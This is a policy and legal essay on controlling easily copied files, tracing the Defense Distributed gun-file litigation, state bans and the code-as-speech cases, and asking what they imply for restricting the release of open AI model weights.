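# Controlling Dangerous Files That Anyone Can Copy: What Printable Guns and Digital Piracy Show About AI Model Weights

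## Why copyable files are hard to control, and where a rule can act

For decades governments and companies have tried to control digital files that cost almost nothing to copy. Film studios and record companies have fought the unlicensed sharing of films and music, and police have pursued people who trade images of child sexual abuse. Since 2013 American authorities have also tried to stop the spread of gun files, the digital designs from which a 3D printer (a machine that builds objects layer by layer) or a computer-controlled mill makes a firearm or its parts. The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does, are also stored in files that cost almost nothing to copy, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Governments and companies now disagree about whether to restrict the publication of weights for the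 most capable models. Earlier attempts to control files offer some evidence of what such restrictions achieve.

### Model weights and open-weight release

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weight is the strength of one of these connections. During training, the network works through a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to improve performance. The first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are a very long list of numbers that fits in a file.

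*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what must accompany the weights file for a model to run: the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model works on), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who has the weights, these components, and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its maker.

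Developers choose how much access to give to their models. Some models are used only inside the company. The public can use others, but only through an app or an interface that lets programmers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back. In all these cases the company keeps the weights, and the model is closed. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but Bengio and colleagues point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and code, and that some carry restrictive licences.

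A person who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, and it costs far less than the original training. Bengio and colleagues cite one DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, and researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Developers use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a minority language, for example, or to medical note-taking. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals. Few users have the skill or motive to do this, but one person who makes an altered version can pass it on to many others, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia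 AI.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A company can cut off all access to a model as long as no one else has the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It could do this because customers used the models through a service and never held the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies that other people had already downloaded.

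A developer who releases a model openly can no longer switch it off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists other powers the developer gives up: updating the safety filters, revoking access, and watching for suspicious patterns of use. The developer can still release a corrected version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

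A developer can stop new downloads of its model's weights with the help of the sites that distribute them, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). But it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and they can pass these on through peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send files directly to one another without a central host. Developers also struggle to enforce limits on who may download the weights in the first place, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the 2023 release of Meta's LLaMA 1 model as a demonstration of this.

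Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them after release. That is an argument for caution, though waiting delays the benefits of open weights. Some research into how models work requires the weights, and an organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential data to a third party. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

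A model's release is irreversible, but the model can still be made harder to find. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal from a large host such as Hugging Face or GitHub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The barrier's value depends on whom it has to stop. Turning away most casual users prevents most of the harm when thousands of them cause it, but if one determined group can cause the harm alone, turning away everyone else may prevent none of it. Someone who worries mainly about fake intimate images can therefore reasonably value the same removal more than someone who worries mainly about biological weapons.

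The question has become pressing in 2026 because the files in circulation are more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies irreversibility as a central difficulty of open-weight models and puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed ones. The report drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its estimate means that a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could within about a year be in a file that anyone can keep. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should assess the risks before they release weights, but concede that this is difficult because new capabilities are hard to predict. Some developers and governments are already pulling back from open release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba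 launched its newest flagship model without the weights while China's commerce ministry was drafting export restrictions.

### What gun files, pirated media and weights have in common

A gun design, a film and a set of model weights are very different, but they pose the same problem for anyone who wants to keep them out of circulation.

Copying a file costs almost nothing. The designer, studio or AI developer pays to make the original, and everyone after that pays only for storage and a download. Price therefore does little to limit the spread of these files, although it does limit the spread of drugs and factory-made guns.

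One surviving copy of a file can also supply everyone. A smuggler who loses nine of every ten rifles to customs has to buy or make more, but if an authority deletes nine of every ten copies of a file, people can replace them from the remaining copies within hours. Deletion may still make the file slower to find or riskier to host, which can matter a good deal.

Finally, the hosts are in many countries. A court can order a company in its jurisdiction to take a file down, but a host abroad may have no duty to obey, or may operate where the file is legal. A peer-to-peer network has no single host that a court could order to remove the file.

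### Six points of control

The law can still govern such files, but a rule aimed only at the copies will probably fall short. It matters which of six stages a rule acts on: the making of the file, its first release, hosting and search, possession, the hardware the file needs, or the use of the file.

A rule on how the file is made applies before there is anything to copy. A government might require AI developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, as they can already do voluntarily, so that less of it ends up in the finished model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times more effective against later harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may remove some of the model's useful abilities.

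At first release, the holder of a file decides whether to let it out. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the Chinese developer has published a framework of conditions for its own future releases, including restrictions on opening the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a broader, tiered system in which the openness of a release depends on demonstrated safety and on the risk in context.

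Once the file is public, attention usually turns to the hosting and search services through which most people would find it. A hosting platform can write terms of service that let it remove any model a user has modified for harmful purposes. Search engines and internet providers can also make a file harder to reach without changing or deleting it.

Possession rules apply to the person who keeps a copy. Many countries, for example, make it a crime merely to possess child sexual abuse material. Authorities can enforce such a rule without finding the original publisher, but they must find the holder, and a file on a private disk gives no outward sign of its presence.

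A file may also be useless without hardware. Many printed gun designs call for metal parts that an ordinary home printer cannot make, so a law can require the sellers of those parts to check their buyers. Model weights need computers to run, though this does not prevent the misuse of smaller models. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

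The last point where a rule can act is when someone uses the file. A court can convict a robber who carried a printed pistol under the same law that covers any other armed robber, whether or not anyone restricted the design. Computer crime law works the same way. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, and breaking into a computer is an offence whatever software the intruder chose. Such laws work through deterrence and punishment. Earlier intervention is sometimes possible with AI, depending on where the model runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a user's own machine, where nobody else is watching, from a general cloud service and a platform dedicated to hosting models. The company running a dedicated platform knows which models its customers are running, and a developer may be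 able to arrange some monitoring with it.

A rule on making or first releasing a file applies to few parties and can prevent copies from existing at all, but it also denies the file to everyone with a lawful purpose. A rule on use leaves lawful users alone but usually takes effect after somebody has done harm.

### What counts as success

Anyone who enforces a rule produces measures of activity, such as the number of files removed, sites blocked or lawsuits filed. These show how busy the enforcers were, or how much of the forbidden conduct remained visible where they looked. Measures of outcome concern the harm that justified the rule, such as crimes with printed guns, sales lost to piracy, or victims of abuse. Activity is much easier to count, because the agency or company has the figures in its own records, but the figures are ambiguous. A host that removes twice as many files as it did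 last year may have become better at finding them, or may have received twice as many.

A fall in visible activity can also mislead because of displacement, the movement of users or suppliers to another source after one closes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pirate site has 100,000 visitors a month and a court orders internet providers to block it. The number of visitors drops to 10,000, a fall of 90 per cent. But if 70,000 of the missing visitors have gone to copies of the site at other addresses, only 20,000 people have stopped using pirated films, and piracy as a whole has fallen by 20 per cent. Neither percentage measures lost sales, and the studio's gain is smaller still because some of those 20,000 will watch something free and buy nothing.

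A control succeeds if it results in less harm than there would have been without it, counting any harm that moved elsewhere. People debating model weights make the same comparison when they discuss marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and older technology, such as web search. Withdrawing one model achieves little if an equally capable one can still be downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Their survey dates from early 2024, before much more capable open models appeared, so it is better evidence of a gap in the research than of a low risk today. Bengio and colleagues add that each release in a series can look acceptable compared with the one before, even as the series raises the total risk substantially. Outcomes are also harder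 to observe for weights than for film sales, because developers cannot see what people do with the weights they download.

Researchers cannot directly observe what would have happened without a rule, and they can seldom assign laws at random. Instead, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes conditions for some people but not for similar people. One example is a blocking order that takes effect in one country but not in its neighbour. People in the neighbouring country serve as the control group, and their behaviour over the same months gives an estimate of what people in the first country would have done without the order.

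## The first printable pistol and the attempt to stop it with export controls, 2013 to 2021

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a nonprofit group in Texas, test-fired the Liberator, the first pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. It was plastic and fired a single shot. The group posted the design files on its website, where anyone in the world could download them for free. Its founder, Cody Wilson, a former law student, wanted printable guns to be available to everyone regardless of gun control laws. On 8 May the US State Department sent the group a letter telling it to take the files down, and it did.

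By then the Liberator files had been online for several days, and more than 100,000 people had downloaded them, according to *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022). A judge who later sided with the group put the downloads in the hundreds of thousands. Far fewer people probably made a pistol. Many downloaders were presumably just curious, since CNN, the Wall Street Journal and others had covered the release. The early design was also unreliable and needed work by hand after printing.

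Some of the downloaders reposted the files, including on The Pirate Bay, a site better known for pirated films and music, where they were still available in 2016. The government's lawyers, Wall, Shumate and colleagues (2017), acknowledged to the Supreme Court in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* that third-party sites were still sharing the files more than four years after the State Department's letter.

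### How posting a file became an export

Federal law let Americans make guns at home for their own use, so the government had no obvious way to forbid the Liberator itself. It turned to the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which lets the President list weapons that nobody may export without a licence. The State Department keeps this list, the US Munitions List, and enforces it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 2013 the list included ordinary pistols as well as warships and missiles.

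The list also covered "technical data", meaning the information needed to design, make or repair a listed weapon, including blueprints and instructions. Under ITAR, a person could export such data without sending anything abroad, because showing it to a foreigner counted as an export even if the foreigner was in the United States. The State Department reasoned that posting a gun file on a public website exported it, since foreigners could read the site.

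ITAR had an exception for information in the "public domain", which meant information already published and generally available. The State Department said the exception covered only material released with the government's permission, which Defense Distributed did not have when it published its files. Without that requirement, anyone could have freed a file from the control by publishing it illegally. But the requirement also meant that a person with a new gun design needed official approval before putting it online.

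Approval had two stages. The publisher first asked the State Department whether a file was on the list. If it was, the publisher needed a licence before posting it, and the department could refuse one whenever it thought refusal "advisable". Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what the department put on the list. Anyone who deliberately posted without a licence risked a fine of more than a million dollars and up to 20 years in prison. The regulations set a target of 45 days for the first stage. Defense Distributed waited nearly two years to learn that most of its files needed a licence, and for a small publisher a wait that long has much the same effect as a refusal.

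### The 2015 lawsuit and the case for delay

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department on 6 May 2015. They argued that the files were speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects, and that the licensing scheme was a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Defense Distributed said that its purpose was to spread knowledge about printing arms, and that ITAR was so vague that people had to guess what they could publish. The government answered that it was regulating exports, not ideas. It said that the files mainly served to make a machine produce a gun, and that unrestricted access would give untraceable weapons to criminals and insurgents abroad.

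The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have let them publish while the case continued. The trial court refused, and in September 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Judge Davis (2016) reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would take away the group's right to publish only temporarily, while files posted under a wrongly granted injunction would stay online "essentially forever", whatever the final judgment.

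Tse and colleagues use the same reasoning when they urge caution before the release of model weights. The reasoning applies only to files that are not yet public, as Davis accepted. But he pointed out that the group had many more files waiting to be published, including instructions for a computer-controlled mill to cut the metal lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. Federal law treats the lower receiver as the firearm, and it normally carries the serial number. The injunction would have let the group publish all of these files at once. Davis did not decide whether gun files are protected speech.

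Judge Edith Jones dissented from Davis's opinion. She thought the State Department had stretched the word "export" beyond what Congress meant. In ordinary usage, she argued, exporting means sending goods to another country, and an American who posts a file in the United States for free is publishing it. She also found the department's position inconsistent, because it said people could circulate the same data at American conferences and trade shows and in libraries, where foreigners could see it too. She added that in nearly forty years of munitions controls, the department had never tried to enforce them against files on the internet, and that Justice Department lawyers had warned since the late 1970s that reviewing such material before publication was probably unconstitutional.

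Jones's last objection was that the restriction was not working. The Liberator files were on The Pirate Bay, and other people had since released designs for printed handguns that fired six and eight shots. Davis replied that the world had plenty of small arms but did not yet have an easy way for unskilled people to make untraceable ones. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but only if the restriction also held back designers other than the one in court, and Jones's examples suggest that it did not.

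The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case in March 2017, according to the order and dissent by Davis and Elrod. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2018, so it went back to the trial court for a decision on the free-speech claim.

### The 2018 settlement and the states' lawsuit

The trial court never made that decision. In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printed weapons posed a unique threat to world peace and national security. Later that month it agreed to settle, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). The State Department promised to change the Munitions List temporarily so that Defense Distributed could publish immediately, and to give the group a letter authorising it to post certain files.

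Huang calls the reversal inexplicable, but von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* reports a possible explanation. According to a State Department spokesman, the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on free speech. This account of the legal advice is second-hand, but it fits the case history. Five Fifth Circuit judges had wanted to rehear the case, and the government had so far won only on which side should bear the risk while the case was pending.

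Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Washington state to stop the release, and more states joined them. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The states worried more about shootings at home than about arms abroad. Someone who prints a gun can avoid licensed dealers and their background checks, and the police cannot trace a gun that has no serial number. Senator Markey's office later made the same case in a letter to President Biden, warning that home printing would undermine the laws that keep guns from violent felons, domestic abusers and terrorists.

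An export rule is poorly suited to that purpose because it controls what foreigners receive. The events of 2018 showed how little it restricted distribution inside the country. Defense Distributed had taken the files off its website by 31 July, after New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action under state law. According to Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the group then sold the files through its website from August to November and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

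### The Commerce Department's rule on machine-ready files

The government also sought a permanent change. In May 2018 the State Department proposed removing most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from the Munitions List, arguing that they gave the United States no critical military advantage. The Commerce Department, which controls exports of ordinary and dual-use goods, would license their export instead.

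The transfer made a large difference for gun files because the Commerce Department generally does not control information that has already been published, and it treats posting on the open internet as publication. Under the original proposal, a person could have freed a gun file from export control by posting it online. Many members of the public objected, and the department changed its plan. Its final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), came out on 23 January 2020 with a new exception for gun files, 15 CFR 734.7(c).

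The exception keeps a file under control after publication if it meets three conditions, which appear in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online edition of its regulations:

- The file is for producing a firearm, or the frame or receiver of one.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format.
- It is ready to go straight into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled mill or similar equipment that can use it to make the gun or part.

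Anyone who wants to post such a file where foreigners can get it therefore needs the Commerce Department's authorisation. The exception was still in force in August 2026.

The rule still allows Americans to publish books and magazine articles about making guns and to discuss designs online. They may also hand or mail a machine-ready file to one another inside the United States, provided that no foreigner receives it. The rule does not seem to cover a file for an ammunition magazine alone, since a magazine is neither a frame nor a receiver. Apparently it also does not cover a design file that the user must first convert into instructions for the printer. The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately drew the line at machine-ready files, reasoning that a file which can directly cause a machine to make a gun is functional and that restricting it does not violate free speech. But conversion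 may be a small step for someone who already owns a printer and knows how to use it.

The states considered this much too weak. They argued that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files, as quoted in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* by the gun control group Everytown. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the new rules came out, and on 6 March 2020 a federal judge stopped the State Department from giving up control of gun files.

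The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 27 April 2021, by two votes to one. Judge Nelson (2021), in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing either department's decision. The dissenting judge objected that this let the new system escape proper oversight. The injunction ended on 26 May (Federal Register, 2021), and control passed to the Commerce Department. In six years of litigation, neither appeals court had decided whether the government could lawfully require a licence to post a gun file.

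### What eight years of control achieved

The State Department failed to get the Liberator files off the internet, but it did restrain Defense Distributed, which as of late 2017 had posted no new gun files without approval since the 2013 letter. The threat of prosecution worked on the group because it had a name, an address and a founder who could go to prison. That threat meant little to an anonymous user of The Pirate Bay or a host in another country.

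Other designers kept working while Defense Distributed waited for permission. The six- and eight-shot handguns that Jones mentioned were available by 2016, and a later printable design, the FGC-9, is a semi-automatic carbine far more capable than the Liberator. Export controls may have slowed this work by keeping one prominent group's files out of circulation, but they did not stop it.

The government never quantified the benefit of the delay. The State Department cited the need to keep weapons data from hostile foreigners and to protect relations with countries that have stricter gun laws. Jones objected that it had given the court no evidence beyond a general claim of national security. By 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that printed guns had little military value, though it still expected unrestricted files to help arms traffickers and dangerous groups. It also said it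 was "inevitable" that people would be able to print commercially viable firearms as printers and materials improved. If that is right, a control of this kind can only cause a delay, and its value depends on what governments do in that time.

The controls may have had a more lasting effect on how Defense Distributed hands out its files. The group resumed publication on its website in 2020, but Krause reports that it now screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States, as well as New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. The State Department had suggested checking citizenship in this way in 2016, and Jones had called the idea "ludicrous" because people can invent personal details online. Screening probably turns away some casual foreign visitors, but it does nothing about the copies of older files on other sites.

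No one knows whether any of this prevented a shooting or an arms deal abroad, and it would be hard to find out. Defense Distributed withdrew its files worldwide on the same day, and the copies on other sites were also available worldwide, so no country could serve as a control group.

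## State bans on sharing gun files, and whether code is speech

States that wanted to stop gun files from circulating within their borders needed their own laws. When New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed in July 2018, he could rely only on the state's general law on negligence and public nuisance. Four months later, the legislature passed a statute that forbids anyone except a registered or licensed manufacturer to print a gun or gun part. It also forbids anyone to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey a digital design or other code that can program a 3D printer to make one. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), both are second-degree crimes, the second most serious of the state's four grades.

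The distribution offence is much broader than the Commerce Department's rule on machine-ready files. It also covers designs that the user must first convert for the printer, and files for magazines and other components. It applies to gifts as well as sales, and to every means of delivery, including the USB drives that Defense Distributed was mailing to customers that autumn.

Because of this law, Defense Distributed's screening turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey. The state thus changed a Texas company's conduct without having to prosecute it. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation also sued, arguing that the files were speech. American courts had last looked closely at that question about 25 years ago, in cases about encryption programs.

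### What Bernstein, Junger and Corley decided

A court hearing such a claim first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does not, the government needs very little justification for its rule. Otherwise, the court then decides how strictly to review the rule.

Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means of serving it, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law is aimed at something other than the message and restricts speech only incidentally. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not restrict more speech than that interest requires. Many laws pass this test. A rule that requires a licence before publication raises the separate problem of prior restraint.

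Programmers write source code in a language that people can read. A program then converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The older rulings depend heavily on this difference.

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Export rules treated encryption software as a munition. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that the State Department refused to let Bernstein share either the source code or the academic paper that described it. He sued and won, and the trial court called even object code speech.

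In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. It held that encryption source code is expressive as cryptographers use it, because they write it to state their hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check them. The panel expressed no opinion on object code. Since the rules required a licence before publication, the judges analysed them as a prior restraint and did not apply intermediate scrutiny. The dissenting judge thought source code was a tool for building an encryption machine. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, so no court has to follow *Bernstein*, though lawyers still cite it. The State Department settled before the rehearing.

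The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. It did not ask whether anyone would use the professor's code that way. The code's function would matter only when a court weighed the government's reasons for the export rules under intermediate scrutiny. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for that review without deciding whether the rules would pass.

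*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, which the defendant had posted as both source and object code. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech, that what a program conveys to an ordinary user may or may not be speech, and that code one programmer sends to another is speech. For code sent between programmers, it treated source and object code alike because a trained person can learn something from either. Although the court considered the code speech, it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on posting the program, because the law was aimed at the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not at anything a reader might learn from it.

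### The Third Circuit's ruling of February 2026

Defense Distributed relied on these cases against New Jersey, but waited more than seven years for an appeals court to consider the argument. The parties spent much of that time disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that a Texas judge should not have sent the case to New Jersey, but the New Jersey court refused to send it back.

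The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled unanimously for the state on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause agreed with the older rulings that the First Amendment can cover computer code. But she held that a court cannot assume that it does, because code is inherently functional. Whoever claims the protection must show that the particular use of the code that the law burdens involves expressing or communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no expressive purpose, use or intent. To tell the difference, a court should look at:

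- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to sheet music, reasoning that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She also said that code is not protected just because people could learn from it. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank can teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank. A rule that all code is speech would also cast doubt on laws against spreading computer viruses.

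Defense Distributed also argued that its files were "information" and that the Supreme Court treats information as speech. Krause read the cases more narrowly. She compared gun files to pilots' charts, which earlier judges had treated as technical tools outside the First Amendment even though they are full of information. A book about mushrooms, by contrast, counted as thought and expression.

The court did not apply these factors to the gun files because it found too few facts in the complaint to do so. A judge can dismiss a lawsuit if the facts alleged in the complaint, the document that starts the lawsuit, would not support the claim even if they were all true. Krause found two gaps in this complaint. The plaintiffs listed many file types without explaining which of them the New Jersey law prohibited, and they included some that the law plainly allowed, such as plain text files about federal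 gun laws. They also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value without explaining how anyone used the files to communicate. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing facts, but they declined.

So New Jersey won without defending its law under the First Amendment. No court decided whether gun designs are speech, which level of scrutiny would apply, or whether the ban would survive it. The Second Amendment claim failed at an even earlier stage, because the plaintiffs did not allege that the law had stopped any of them from printing a gun. The only claim to get a full answer was that the statute was too vague. Krause rejected it because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact that juries can decide.

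People have nevertheless read the ruling in opposite ways. Everytown had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, and the title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code because it confirmed that code can be speech. Cody Wilson told Courthouse News that the court had purposefully evaded the question. Bloomberg's reading is closer to the opinion, which would allow a challenge by a better-prepared plaintiff.

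### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to take the case. It argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Judges treat incitement and threats as speech before asking whether the government may punish them, even though both have practical effects. Defense Distributed says courts should do the same with code that conveys information, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger*. It adds that gun files do nothing by themselves, since printing a gun also takes other software, equipment, materials and human judgment. It also warns that the new test forces people with unfamiliar technology to provide an expert's explanation of it before they have had a chance to gather evidence.

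The two appeals courts disagree, since Krause rejected *Junger* by name. For New Jersey, the disagreement mainly affects the burden of justification. Under *Junger* the state would have to justify its law with evidence, while under the Third Circuit's test it need not do so until the publisher has shown an expressive use. But *Junger* concerned source code that a teacher had written for people to read, and the plaintiffs never explained how far a gun design resembles that. The Supreme Court might prefer to wait for a case with fuller facts. The petition also raises the question of whether New Jersey should have returned the case to Texas, and the justices could rule on that without addressing code.

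New Jersey at first waived its right to respond in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), No. 26-184, according to the Supreme Court's docket. On 24 September the Court asked for a response anyway, which suggests that at least one justice wanted to examine the case more closely. The state filed its brief in opposition on 25 November. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

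### California's suit and the turn to possession

California has banned the distribution of gun files to unlicensed people since 2023. Since 1 January 2026, it has also banned promoting or facilitating the unlicensed manufacture of guns. Five weeks after that ban took effect, the state and the city of San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, a Florida company that publishes printable gun designs, along with a related company called CTRLPew and three men who run them.

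The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the defendants offer anyone more than 150 free designs for guns and prohibited accessories. An analyst in the attorney general's office downloaded the catalogue from a California internet address in June 2024 and the new designs in March 2025. In January 2026 the analyst downloaded everything again, by then more than 240 files. State staff followed the instructions for one design, a frame for a Glock-style pistol. The frame took about seven and a half hours to print, and a firearms agent assembled a working gun in another hour with parts bought elsewhere. According to the complaint, the gun used to kill UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson in 2024 was based on a version of the same design.

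California wants a court order to stop the distribution and $25,000 from each defendant for each violation of either gun law. The defendants may dispute the state's allegations. If they are accurate, a legal threat does not deter every publisher that the authorities can find, because the ban had been in force for more than two years without stopping this one, whose officers the state could name. Defense Distributed, in the same position, had chosen to comply with New Jersey's law.

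Even a complete victory for California would not recall the files already released. The Gatalog's own site holds only links to Odysee, a video and file-sharing platform that California did not sue, and anyone can copy the whole catalogue as the analyst did. A court order might do more to limit future designs. The complaint describes a group that tests its designs, approves each release and adds detailed instructions so that strangers can build the gun. If the group stopped this work, newcomers might have more trouble finding reliable new designs.

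The complaint also gives a rough idea of the harm. San Francisco police recovered about 40 guns with printed components between 2022 and 2025, out of hundreds of ghost guns linked to crimes. California as a whole recovered more than 11,000 ghost guns and machine-gun conversion devices a year from 2021 to 2025. That total includes guns built from kits, so it is poor evidence of the harm from gun files.

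CTRLPew took the dispute to a federal court in Florida. Defense Distributed reports that on 27 February 2026, about two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, the judge there called that court's approach persuasive and adopted its five factors. It says the judge refused temporary protection, again because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts.

Lawmakers in New Jersey and Colorado have also targeted possession of gun files. A possession offence lets police charge someone who has a design but has not yet printed it, though they are most likely to find the file while searching for something else. It also changes the speech question, because a person who only keeps a file is not communicating with anyone. A journalist or historian who keeps a file to study it would have a better claim to an expressive use than someone who has already bought the metal parts for the gun.

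### Whether model weights are speech

If a government restricts the release of model weights, a developer may make the same argument as Defense Distributed, and *Bernstein* would be an obvious precedent to cite. When the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on AI systems in 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which both favour open technology, warned that limits on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue.

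Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagrees. He argues that people write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow a short program that creates a small model, he says, but even a skilled engineer cannot understand the model's weights by reading them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights that training produces. They liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

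That comparison is weaker than it looks because the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, and the Second Circuit in *Corley* accepted that object code can be speech between programmers. If a court followed *Corley*, it would not rule out weights as speech solely because nobody can read them directly.

The Third Circuit's factors produce a mixed result for model weights. Their technical nature counts against coverage, because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote as a message. So does their ordinary use, since most people who download a model want to run it. The other three factors depend more on who is sharing the file and why. A company that supplies weights so that customers can run a chatbot on their own machines is delivering a working product. A university group that shares an experimental model's weights so that others can check its findings is communicating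 with fellow scientists, even if the file is the same. It is also unclear what the file conveys, because weights contain a great deal of information about the training data and how the model works, but a person needs a computer and specialised methods to extract any of it.

Researchers who study weights therefore have the strongest case for coverage. They try to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, and they need those numbers to check one another's claims about them. Mark and Scher point out that the field still understands very little about how models work inside, but scientists often share data because they do not yet understand it. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) argues that the First Amendment protects data in general. Blackman is one of Defense Distributed's lawyers, and the Third Circuit has since rejected his reading of the main precedent.

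Rozenshtein accepts that scientific data such as a seismograph's raw output is as hard to read as model weights, and that the First Amendment may protect it. He distinguishes weights because people mainly use them to run models, not to describe anything. That distinction works if a court decides by the main use. The Third Circuit's test is more generous, because it excludes only code with no expressive purpose at all and looks at the particular use that the law burdens. A researcher might meet it even if nearly everyone else who downloads the model just wants to run it. Krause's comparison with pilots' charts counts against protection, since a chart also carries information and is still a tool.

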